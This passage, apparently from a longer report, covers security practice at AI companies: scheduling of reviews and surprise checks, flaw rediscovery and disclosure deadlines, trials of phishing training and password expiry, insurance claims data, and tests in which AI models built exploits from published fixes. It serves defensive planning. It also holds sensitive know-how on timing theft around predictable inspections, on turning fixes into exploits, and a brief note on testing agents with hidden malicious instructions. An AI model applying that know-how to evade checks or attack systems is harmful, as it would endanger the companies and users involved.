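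The loss is hard to estimate for model weights. If a company valued its weights at GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million and thought a broken alarm created a 5% yearly chance of theft, L would be $3.9 million, and the best interval for a $10,000 check would be about two months. A half-yearly review would be too infrequent for that alarm, but might be more frequent than necessary for a minor rule about visitor badges.

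Simulations of drug-factory inspections in *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) give a similar result. The best time to inspect came earlier as the penalty for a manufacturing failure rose. A rule that ignored the penalty performed about as well as one that accounted for it when the penalty was small, but it did worse by comparison as the penalty grew.

A company could sort its practices into a few groups, such as monthly, half-yearly and yearly, rather than give each practice its own elaborate schedule. It could move a practice to another group when the practice's failure rate or the likely loss changed. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reviews studies of single structural components in which inspections at regular intervals cost about the same as schedules computed to be optimal.

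### Predictable dates and surprise checks

For accidental failures, regular dates make the best use of a fixed number of checks. If a company checked the example practice at random times, still averaging two checks a year, the practice would be broken 9.1% of the time instead of 4.8%. About one in seven gaps between checks would last more than a year, and failures are more likely to fall within the long gaps.

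People can plan around regular dates, though, a practice economists call "window dressing". An administrator who knows the next review is in January can open an unauthorized connection in July and remove it in December. A team that has stopped reading its alarms can start again a week before the reviewers arrive.

*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports an experiment in which inspectors enforced a ban on selling hake in fish markets and varied how often and how predictably they visited. Vendors were about 3.5 times as likely to hide fish when visits were frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement. In markets with predictable visits, frozen fish also rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second. Frequent visits gave vendors more chances to work out the schedule. A company that doubles the number of reviews but keeps the dates predictable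 could have the same problem.

A good surprise schedule gives staff no clue about when the next check will come. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes inspection plans in which the gaps follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of an inspection tomorrow doesn't depend on how many have already taken place. A company can achieve this by drawing a random number every morning. If the chance of a check is 1.1% each day, it would make about four a year. An insider who kept an unauthorized connection open for 30 days would face about a 28% chance of a check during that time, but one who needed only four hours to copy the weights would face a chance of less than 0.2%. Surprise checks therefore discourage neglect and long-running schemes, but a company needs continuous monitoring to stop a quick theft.

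In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) work out when inspections should be random and when they should come on fixed dates. In their model, a firm's quality can be high or low, and greater effort makes high quality more likely. A regulator can learn the current quality only by paying for an inspection. The result becomes public and affects the firm's reputation, on which its profits depend. If the regulator mainly wants to make the firm try harder, random inspections achieve this at the lowest cost, because the firm has the same reason to make an effort every day. If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because right after an inspection the regulator already knows the firm's quality and would learn little from another visit.

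When both purposes matter, the best policy is to leave a firm alone for a set period after an inspection. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

Fixed dates suit a half-yearly review because reviewers need information to decide which practices to keep. In the model, poor quality tends to last, so a firm that stops trying after one inspection may still be in bad shape at the next. But an insider at an AI company who copies files soon after a review and then restores the settings may leave nothing for the next reviewer to find. The company would do better to keep the fixed reviews and also allow surprise checks at any time, including the day after a review. Adding one surprise check a year would reduce accidental downtime only from 4.8% to about 4.1%, so the main benefit would be deterrence.

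A small security team can't make surprise inspections of everything. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that police with limited resources may do best by concentrating them in occasional bursts, and find support in Belgian traffic data. A security team could choose one cluster at random and examine it thoroughly instead of looking briefly at every cluster.

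Varas and colleagues also assume that the regulator commits to a policy in advance. Achim and Knoepfle (2025) instead study an overseer who decides continually whether to keep trusting someone and whether to inspect. This overseer is closer to a security manager who can cancel a planned check during a busy week. Random inspections arise in this model too, when trust is high.

Staff can also help by reporting their own failures. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that when the inspected party can disclose its own lapses, regular inspections achieve the most compliance. The inspector suspends inspections while the party admits to a lapse, since there is nothing to discover. For this to work inside a company, hiding a broken practice must be worse for an engineer than reporting it. If managers punish every report, engineers will have good reason to stay silent and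 hope the reviewers miss the problem.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

A company that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it before the repair. Let h be the rate at which others rediscover the flaw, and D the number of days it stays secret, with h measured per day. If the rate is constant, the chance of at least one rediscovery is

1 − e^(−hD)

In 2017, before AI models could find zero-days, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND put the chance that someone else rediscovers a flaw at 5.7% a year. At that rate, the chance over 90 days is only about 1.4%. At a purely illustrative rate of 20% a month, it would be about 48%. A company that wanted to keep the risk below 5% could keep the flaw secret for more than ten months at the lower rate, but for only a week at the higher one.

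The risk also grows with the number of flaws kept secret. Suppose a review produces 30 flaws and each stays private for 90 days. Even at a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year per flaw, the chance that someone else finds at least one of them is about 35%, if the discoveries are independent. Repairing the most dangerous flaws first matters more than agreeing on a single secrecy period for the whole list. A company can also add the rate of leaks to h, since someone who reads a stolen report doesn't need to rediscover anything.

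A constant rate of rediscovery is probably too simple, because rediscoveries tend to come early. In an article on a 2017 study, Naked Security reported data in which about 40% of the rediscovered Android flaws were found again within three months, possibly because a new research tool or technique leads several people to the same code at once. In that case, a yearly average understates the danger just after discovery, when the repair is usually unfinished.

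For a hosted system, D should be the time the repair takes. If the flaw is in another company's firmware, D includes the time the vendor takes to fix it and the time the operator takes to install the fix, so the vendor controls much of the delay.

### Deadlines that hurry the vendor

A finder who tells a vendor about a flaw usually can't force it to write a fix, but can threaten to publish. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body, such as the American coordination center CERT/CC, that decides how long a vendor should have before publication. The vendor then chooses when to release its fix. Working faster costs more, and the vendor bears only part of the damage that attackers do to its customers, so it tends to release the fix later than would be best for society. A shorter deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, but publishing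 the flaw before the fix is ready also helps attackers.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these effects interact. Suppose developing a fix costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a fix in 60 days costs $60,000. Attackers who already know the flaw do $1,000 of damage a day while it stays secret. Once it is published, the damage rises to $16,000 a day until the fix is out. The vendor bears a quarter of the damage, and customers install the fix at once.

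| Deadline | Vendor releases the fix | Development cost | Damage from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Day 30 | $120,000 | $330,000 | $450,000 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Without a deadline, delaying the fix by a day on day 60 would save the vendor about $1,000 in development and add only $250 to its share of the damage, so it keeps waiting. With a 60-day deadline, the same delay would add $4,000, so the vendor releases the fix on the day of the deadline. A 10-day deadline is too short, because the vendor still takes 30 days and its customers spend 20 of them exposed to attackers who have read the announcement.

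Arora and colleagues reach a similar result with a more general model. In it, the public body does best by shortening the protected period, and the vendor sometimes releases the fix at disclosure. They also show that giving a vendor more time doesn't always lead to a better fix. The best number of days depends on costs that outsiders rarely know, so the model supports having a deadline more strongly than it supports any particular length, such as 90 days.

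Much of this reasoning doesn't apply when a company finds a flaw in a system it runs. It doesn't need to threaten itself with publication, and announcing the flaw before the repair would only help attackers. But the company may bear only part of the damage, because criminals who steal model weights could use them against people who have never been its customers. Managers might then postpone an expensive repair longer than the public would want. A private deadline could put pressure on them without helping attackers, for example if every overdue repair were reported to the board or a regulator.

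Customers' choices also matter less for a hosted AI service. *Network Security* models customers who decide whether to buy a program and whether to install its updates, and a seller who sets the price and decides whether to disclose flaws. Users of a hosted service have no such updates to install, so telling them about a flaw doesn't speed up the repair.

### Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

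Computer security experts often warn against relying on secrecy, while soldiers assume it helps. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains the disagreement by asking separately how much publication would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
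| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In the open-source case, disclosure tells attackers little they couldn't have found themselves, while many programmers can study the flaw and fix their own systems. In the military case, an army can order its own soldiers to repair a weak gate, so publication would mainly help the enemy. The information-sharing case is harder because attackers and defenders would both benefit from the details, and defenders need a way to share them only with one another. Disclosing information already in the public domain makes little difference to either side.

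Swire also explains why secrecy often works worse for computers than for military bases. A hidden trap may stop the first attack, but it is less useful once attackers know where it is, and many computer systems let them try repeatedly with little effort. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes a variable L in the model for how much an attacker learns from each attempt. This L is different from the loss L in the formula for review intervals. Swire ranks his variables only as high or low, so the model can't be used to calculate how many days to keep a flaw secret.

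Programmers on a security mailing list disputed parts of the argument. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes one exchange in which Swire answers the objection that an attacker can run any program as many times as needed. He points out that this may be impossible when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access.

That exception applies to part of an AI company. Outsiders can send a public inference service thousands of requests and learn from the answers, so keeping its filters secret gives limited protection. They have far fewer chances to probe the network that manages the servers, and each attempt may set off an alarm. Secrecy therefore protects that network better, except against insiders, who can learn about it without attacking anything.

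An unrepaired flaw in a company's own configuration fits Swire's military case, because the company knows who its defenders are and can order them to repair it, so nobody outside needs the details. After the repair, the details are of little use to attackers against that company. If other companies have made the same mistake, publication may help their defenders a lot, but it may also help attackers who reach them first. Warning those companies privately before publishing would give their defenders a chance to make the repair before the details become public. A flaw in a widely used server controller calls for information sharing from the start.

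A company may also want secrecy to win customers or protect trade secrets. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats this motive separately from security. If reviewers record the motive for keeping each finding secret, the company will find it harder to hide an embarrassing but harmless finding in the name of security.

### Whether finding flaws pays at all

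In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questions whether researchers should look for flaws in widely used software. His argument depends on the patch gap, during which attackers can exploit a flaw that the vendor's fix has revealed. If the researcher had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would ever have found it.

Let C_pub be the damage attackers do after publication and C_priv the damage they do while they alone know of the flaw. Let p be the chance that someone else rediscovers it. Rescorla makes the pessimistic assumption that any such finder is an attacker. Disclosure then reduces the expected damage only if

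p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p must be greater than 80% if secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, but greater than only 20% if they do four times as much.

Rescorla estimated the rate of discovery from a government database of vulnerabilities. He used the rediscovery formula above, but wrote the rate as 1/θ, where θ is the average time until discovery. His fit for the whole data set gave a θ of 48.6 months, which means a 22% chance of rediscovery in a year. He thought this was probably too high because of how he had to sample the data. In separate analyses of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no clear evidence that flaws were becoming rarer. If the supply of flaws is very large, fixing one makes little difference, because an attacker will probably find another.

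Rescorla then considered what would happen if every flaw were eventually rediscovered. Keeping a flaw secret could still be the better choice, because it delays the damage and most people would rather suffer damage later than now. If damage next year counts 3% less than damage today, he calculated, discovery by an attacker would have to be about 12% more harmful than discovery by a researcher for disclosure to be the better choice. If it counts 12% less, discovery by an attacker would have to be 52% more harmful. He doubted that the difference in harm was usually so large, since defenders tend to notice when attackers use a secret flaw widely.

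That reasoning is weaker for model weights. A thief may need to use a secret flaw only once, against one company, and the theft may go unnoticed. C_priv could then be many times larger than C_pub, and even a small chance of rediscovery would justify action.

Rescorla also assumed that people find flaws in random order. In a 2004 mailing-list discussion, another participant objected that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. The objection may be stronger now, because attackers and defenders who run similar AI models on the same code may find many of the same flaws. That would raise p and make fixing those flaws more worthwhile.

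A later model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers need few resources to search for zero-days. When searching takes many resources, hackers gain more from reading about flaws someone else has found. AI reduces the resources needed to search, which strengthens the case for disclosure, at least for software whose users have to install their own fixes.

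A company that repairs its own hosted system escapes most of Rescorla's difficulty, as he partly acknowledges in a footnote on fixing flaws without disclosing them. It can close the flaw everywhere before anyone outside hears of it, so C_pub is close to zero. If F is the cost of finding and repairing the flaw, the work pays when

p × C_priv > F

For example, if the work costs $50,000 and an attack would cost $10 million, p only needs to exceed 0.5%. Even at 5.7% a year, p would reach that level in about a month if the flaw went unrepaired. Searching can still waste money if it mostly turns up flaws that no attacker would find or use, so reviewers should concentrate on the systems that protect the weights.

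The company loses this advantage when the flaw is in firmware or software that others also use. Attackers can compare the old version with the new one to work out what the vendor fixed, and Rescorla mentions persistent rumors that they were already doing so. Attackers may therefore learn about the flaw from the fix even if the vendor publishes no details, and C_pub then depends on how quickly the company and everyone else install the fix.

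## Trials and claims data on which security practices work

A security practice can work as designed and still do little to stop attackers. The models of review intervals assume that a working practice protects the company, so reviewers have to check that separately. Researchers have run randomized trials of only a few practices, most notably phishing training. For many others, the best evidence comes from insurers, who can compare the practices of companies that did and didn't file claims.

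### Phishing training

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or file, or to reveal a password. Many companies send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks, a method called embedded training.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested phishing training at a large company whose businesses include logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months, the company sent eight imitation phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. It chose half of them at random to see a training page if they fell for an email. That half clicked more often than the other half (3,593 times against 3,087) and took dangerous actions, such as typing in a password, more often (2,730 times against 2,155). As the halves were about the same size, training raised the click rate from roughly 5.2% to 6.1% of emails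 sent.

The page may have made people overconfident. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the page had blocked a real attack. But only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative. Reading the training page was also optional, and a compulsory course might have had a different effect.

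*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that training had a small benefit at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organization. The trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The wording of the email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about resetting their Outlook account and 30.8% clicking on one about vacation policy.

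More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had not. Each additional static-page session an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Neither comparison was randomized, because employees decided for themselves whether to finish, and only people who kept clicking could complete several sessions. Ho and colleagues still suspect that the content made some difference, since the same self-selection should have affected both kinds of training.

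They also looked at the mandatory yearly security course for all employees. People who had just finished it did no better on the imitation emails than people who had taken it many months earlier. This is weaker evidence than the trial because there was no group that never took the course. The trial was limited too, since it covered one organization and counted clicks rather than stolen passwords. The error page may also have made some of the control group suspicious.

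Another trial helps explain why training has so little effect. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three imitation phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks and found that training helped somewhat. But a notice warning of consequences for failing again worked at least as well as the training, so the benefit probably came from the reminder. Forcing the most susceptible employees to complete the training did not significantly improve their results, and neither did rewards for reporting suspicious emails.

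Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. The firm randomly assigned them to video lessons, the same lessons with interactive exercises, or no training before a test with a simulated phishing email. Training had no significant effect on how often people clicked or reported the email. Fifteen percent of recipients clicked hard emails, which had few warning signs and fitted the recipient's work, while 7% clicked easy ones. Regulations required the firm to train most of its staff, so the untrained group was small and the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

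Some studies are more favorable. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous training cut susceptibility to phishing by 52% within six to eight months, although its methods did not fully rule out other explanations. Changing the email can multiply the failure rate many times over, so a fall over several months is convincing only if an untrained group received the same emails and improved less. In *Beyond the Click* (2026), Dawkins and Haney of NIST still described the value of such training as hotly debated.

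A company's own records can also mislead its reviewers. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 phishing tests sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, the researchers attributed only 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points to the earlier click and the training page shown after it. They concluded that those lasting differences explain most repeat clicking. A reviewer who saw only the raw click rates might conclude that the training page had made people more likely to click.

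For an AI company, reducing clicks may not prevent a breach. Suppose an attacker sends a convincing email to 20 administrators, each of whom has a 10% chance of clicking. If they decide independently, at least one will click 88% of the time. Training that lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, matching the average improvement at UC San Diego Health, would reduce this only to 82%. The company would gain more from protections that still work after someone clicks. Ho and colleagues suggest hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

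Other parts of a phishing program, such as email warnings, may be worth keeping. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues also randomly assigned a third of employees to see a short warning on the simulated phishing emails. That group clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for the third who saw no warning. The true benefit may be smaller, because the company put these warnings only on its simulated emails and employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

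The company also added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email. Security staff had to examine only one or two reports a day after automatic sorting. A reviewer could reasonably keep the warnings and the button while replacing long training pages with brief reminders. Dropping training altogether may be illegal for some companies, since rules such as HIPAA require it.

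### Forced password changes

For decades, companies made their staff change their passwords every few months so that anyone who had stolen an old one would lose access. This made more sense when cracking a password took months of computing, because the password might expire first.

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested whether changing a password locks out someone who stole the old one. They obtained scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required users to change their passwords every three months. For 7,752 of these accounts, they cracked at least one password that the user had later replaced.

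The researchers then wrote a program to guess a later password from an earlier one. It made small changes such as capitalizing a letter, moving a symbol or increasing the last digit by one. They used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which changes to try first, then tested the program on the rest. With unlimited guesses, such as when a thief has a file locked with the new password, the program succeeded in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. When a login page allowed only a few attempts, the program could still get into 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average.

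Choosing a strong password did not prevent this. When accounts were ranked by password strength, the program succeeded on 54% of those in the weakest fifth and 40% of those in the strongest. Someone who has worked hard to invent a good password may prefer to alter it slightly rather than invent another.

The 41% figure covers only accounts where the researchers had already cracked a password, so it may be too high for accounts in general. But even if the program had failed on every account they left out, its success rate would still have been about 31%. The researchers had no comparable accounts without forced changes, so they couldn't test whether the rule also leads people to choose weaker passwords.

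Forced password changes stopped this attack in most accounts, but they came late. Under a three-month rule, a thief who steals a password at a random moment can use it for about 45 days on average before it expires, which is more than enough time to copy a model's weights.

NIST once recommended regular password changes. In 2017, seven years after the 2010 study, it advised organizations against requiring them, and in its 2025 revision it prohibited the requirement. Organizations must still force a change when they have evidence that a password has been compromised. A company with half-yearly reviews would have held about 30 of them between the study and the prohibition. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier sign of trouble, a 1999 survey in which half of the respondents linked their passwords through a common element.

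One study at one university may not have been enough to change a national standard, but a company could easily have checked its own staff's passwords. Most systems ask for the old password when a user sets a new one, so they can count how many new passwords differ from the old ones by only a character or two, without storing either. If most do, reviewers have direct evidence that the rule achieves little in their own company.

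The study does not apply to the random keys that programs use to log in to one another. Nobody can guess a new random key from the old one, so replacing keys regularly still locks out someone who stole an old one. An AI company that stops making people change their passwords should keep replacing the keys that give programs access to its model weights.

### What insurance claims show

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies that compare security practices with what happened to real organizations. Industry produced 11 and academics seven. They found that the most effective practice was reducing the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, followed by installing patches quickly.

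In one study, the insurance broker Marsh asked companies about 11 practices and compared their answers with their claims. The ratios below show how much more likely a claim was at companies without a practice than at companies with it.

| Practice | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Hardening: closing unneeded connections and tightening settings | 5.58 |
| Limiting and supervising powerful accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring staff computers and servers | 2.23 |
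| Security training | 1.76 |
| Filtering email | 1.56 |
| Multifactor authentication | 1.44 |

Retiring practices from the bottom of this table upward would be a mistake. Multifactor authentication had the lowest ratio of the 11 practices, but Microsoft found that it made attackers 99% less likely to take over an individual account. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it inconsistently, so attackers look for the accounts that lack it. Marsh's clients may also be large companies that attract more capable attackers.

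Security training ranks higher than multifactor authentication, although the randomized trials found that phishing training changes behavior very little. Training might reduce claims in ways that click rates don't capture, but a well-run company is also likely to have many other good practices. An invented example shows how this could produce a ratio like Marsh's even if training did nothing. Suppose 500 companies have careful technical staff and a 2% chance of a claim, while another 500 have careless staff and a 6% chance. If 80% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones train their employees, 3.1% of companies with training will file a claim, compared with 5.1% of those without. The ratio is about 1.7, close to the 1.76 in the table.

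Another study in the review shows a clearer sign of this problem. Among ransomware victims, 69% of organizations with multifactor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help restore lost files, so the organizations that used one were probably better prepared in general. The bias can also run the other way. Financial firms invest heavily in security but suffer many attacks because criminals have more to gain from them, so a simple comparison could make their practices look useless. Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a survey of cyber risk research, also warns that simple statistical comparisons can give spurious results.

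The evidence for reducing the attack surface is stronger because it doesn't depend on Marsh alone. Academic studies found more signs of compromise at large companies with more open network ports and at organizations that offered risky services to the internet. The mechanism is also obvious, since attackers can't use a connection that doesn't exist. But some exposure comes from an organization's size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

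The insurer Coalition found that organizations using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim. Those with exposed devices from Fortinet, which sells remote-access equipment, were three times as likely. Woods and Seymour caution that such figures don't prove the products caused the losses. Reviewers still have reason to check the products a company relies on as well as its rules.

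Reviewers should also ask how well a company carries out each practice. Having backups made no significant difference to whether ransomware victims paid the ransom, but 65% of victims that could recover their systems paid, compared with 84% of those that couldn't. Reviewers would therefore learn more by having engineers restore a system from a backup than by asking whether the company has backups.

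Commercial interests may have affected some of this evidence. Woods and Seymour both held positions at Coalition, whose claims report is among the studies they reviewed, and Microsoft and Google evaluated their own login protections. Woods and Seymour point out that the leading practices are routine maintenance, which is hard to sell as a product, so commercial bias is a less likely explanation for their strong results. The age of the data is a harder problem because the newest studies date from 2023, before attackers had today's AI agents.

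### What applies to AI companies

Most of these results come from organizations whose main attackers are ordinary criminals. A criminal who finds one company well protected can move on to another, so part of the benefit of hardening may come from being a less attractive target than other companies. A state that wants a particular company's model weights has no reason to move on. If so, hardening would reduce the risk from that state by less, and the company could not rely on Marsh's ratio of 5.58.

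In Google's data, asking users to confirm a login on their own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. An attacker who made five independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. An AI company should still use this protection, but it also needs another defense in case an attacker gets past it.

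AI companies' staff also differ from the people in the trials. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their results would apply to software companies with specialized staff. Engineers may be better at recognizing phishing, but their accounts often have access to more valuable systems. Engineers may also receive more convincing emails than those in the trials, which were mostly standard templates. Rozema and Davis found with their hard emails that a message that fits the recipient's work can double the click rate, and attackers can now use AI to write such messages cheaply.

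The phishing and password studies are of little use against insiders, who already have working accounts. Limits on powerful accounts are more relevant, but the claims data don't separate insider theft from other losses. A training page is no use to the company's own AI agents, and an agent that logs in with a random key has no password habits to exploit. But engineers can measure a protection for agents more precisely than one for staff, provided that agents behave the same way in real work, because they can test the same agent thousands of times. For example, they can hide a malicious instruction in a document and count how often the agent follows it.

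Claims data can't show which practices prevent theft of model weights, because there are too few companies and too few known thefts. If a practice halved the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 company-years with the practice and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten companies, that would take more than 450 years. Five years without a known theft at ten companies would also be weak evidence of good security, because the true risk could still be almost 6% a year for each company and some thefts might have gone unnoticed.

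Companies can run useful trials on events that happen more often than thefts. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,693 people in each group to detect a five-point difference in phishing failures. A large AI company might have enough staff for that, and smaller ones could pool their results. Engineers could also turn on a new alarm in randomly chosen clusters and compare how quickly hired testers are caught in clusters with and without it. These trials measure steps toward a theft, so reviewers would still have to judge whether an attacker could take another route.

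## Measurements of how fast flaws are found, exploited and fixed

A company can spend months testing whether an alarm helps, but it has much less time to deal with a flaw in its software. If it left every flaw to its half-yearly review, a flaw made public at a random time would wait about three months on average. In tests published in June 2026, an AI model used one browser fix to build a working attack in just under an hour. Flaws are also becoming harder to keep private. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days in widely used software, and Anthropic both shortened the time they give vendors before publishing a flaw.

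### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people found the same flaw before AI models could find zero-days. For RAND, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of about 200 exploits, which are programs or techniques that use a flaw to attack a system. They checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public and estimated a rate of 5.7% a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other common software, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year.

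The samples may explain much of the difference. Hackers who collect exploits prefer flaws that others will struggle to find, while people who report bugs to vendors often search the same popular programs. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody, so both estimates may be too low. Even at a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, the formula gives a chance of only about 5% over 90 days, so keeping a flaw secret for three months was fairly safe.

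*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains Project Zero's view that AI has made it more likely for several parties, including malicious ones, to discover the same bug. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes a rising rate of rediscovery as models improve. Both organizations see many bug reports and are well placed to notice a change, but neither has published a rediscovery rate.

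The public evidence consists mostly of individual cases. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for free. When the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported it in April 2026, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Someone who sorts such reports also said that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, near-identical reports arrive within days. Anand presumably picked a striking example, and nobody knows how many flaws in other stores were found by only one person. Still, ten people had already reported this flaw, so someone who meant to exploit it could easily have found it too.

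Anthropic's own records also hint that separate searchers find the same flaws. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noticed several flaws that maintainers seemed to have fixed before Anthropic reported them. He also mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that a group called AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered some of its totals in November because many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. Those duplicates suggest that repeated searches with similar models tend to find the same flaws, but they don't measure how often outsiders find them too, because they came from one company's models.

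Under the rediscovery formula, a finder who shortens the secret period from 90 days to 30 faces the same risk as before if the rate of rediscovery has tripled. Anthropic hasn't shown that it has, although the rate may have risen by more.

AI services might also leak details of unfixed flaws directly. In May 2026, a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) worried that maintainers were using public AI services to write fixes and advisories for flaws still under embargo. If the operator trains a later model on those conversations, other users may find the flaws more easily. The contributor raised this as a question and gave no example of it happening. A company can still avoid the risk with little effort by keeping unfixed flaws out of any AI service that may train on its prompts.

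### How soon attackers use a flaw

Google's security consultancy Mandiant measures the time from the release of a fix to the first known attack. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimates an average of minus seven days for 2025, meaning the first known attack came, on average, a week before the fix.

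A negative average can include flaws that attackers exploited only after a fix was released. If they exploited one flaw 30 days before its fix and another 16 days after, the average would also be minus seven days. Long-running secret attacks can lower the average a great deal. Mandiant can count only flaws that someone has caught attackers using, so the average leaves out flaws that nobody exploits and attacks that nobody notices.

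Most flaws fall outside such averages. *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, from the security company Rapid7, puts the share of published flaws with confirmed exploitation at 0.8% in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. Rapid7 also tracked how long flaws took to enter CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. These figures are above zero partly because CISA adds a flaw only after someone has reported an attack, which may have begun much earlier.

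Both companies' figures mostly cover attacks from before AI models became good at writing exploits. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well those models can work out an attack from a published fix. Specialists used to need days or weeks to do this. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have prevented it.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) first tested models on 18 fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Each model had the changed source code and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but no internet access. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, could make the old version crash for 14 of the 18 flaws. It built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all within about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox,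 publishes source code changes before it sends the finished update to users, and the median delay for these fixes was 19 days. An attacker with the same model could have built the exploits well before users could install the updates.

The researchers then tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for the core of Microsoft Windows, whose source code isn't public. The model crashed the system with 18 of the flaws they repaired. For eight, it produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's service for updating company computers typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of them. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those and took full control with one. Security teams that use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may need to reconsider.

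The company that makes the model ran these tests in a laboratory, with the model's safeguards switched off. The Firefox exploits attacked one component run outside the full browser, and the Windows exploits needed an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. A real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. The results therefore show that writing the exploit no longer causes much delay, but not that every unpatched machine will be attacked within an hour.

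Some real cases have moved almost as fast. The Decoder reports that Anand used a language model to build an exploit from a fix to React, a popular tool for building websites, in 30 minutes. In April 2026, researchers published a flaw called Copy Fail, which they had found in a one-hour AI scan. It gave attackers full control of nearly every version of Linux released since 2017, and Iranian attackers were using it within days. An embargo on a related Linux flaw the following week lasted hours.

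Exploiting flaws is now the most common way attackers break into companies. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* attributes 31% of breaches to exploited flaws and 13% to stolen or misused passwords and other login details, previously the leading cause. The data come from nearly 100 contributors, including investigators, police and insurers, and cover October 2024 to November 2025. The percentages leave out breaches caused by mistakes or by people abusing their own access, so they don't show whether software flaws or insiders pose the greater risk to an AI company.

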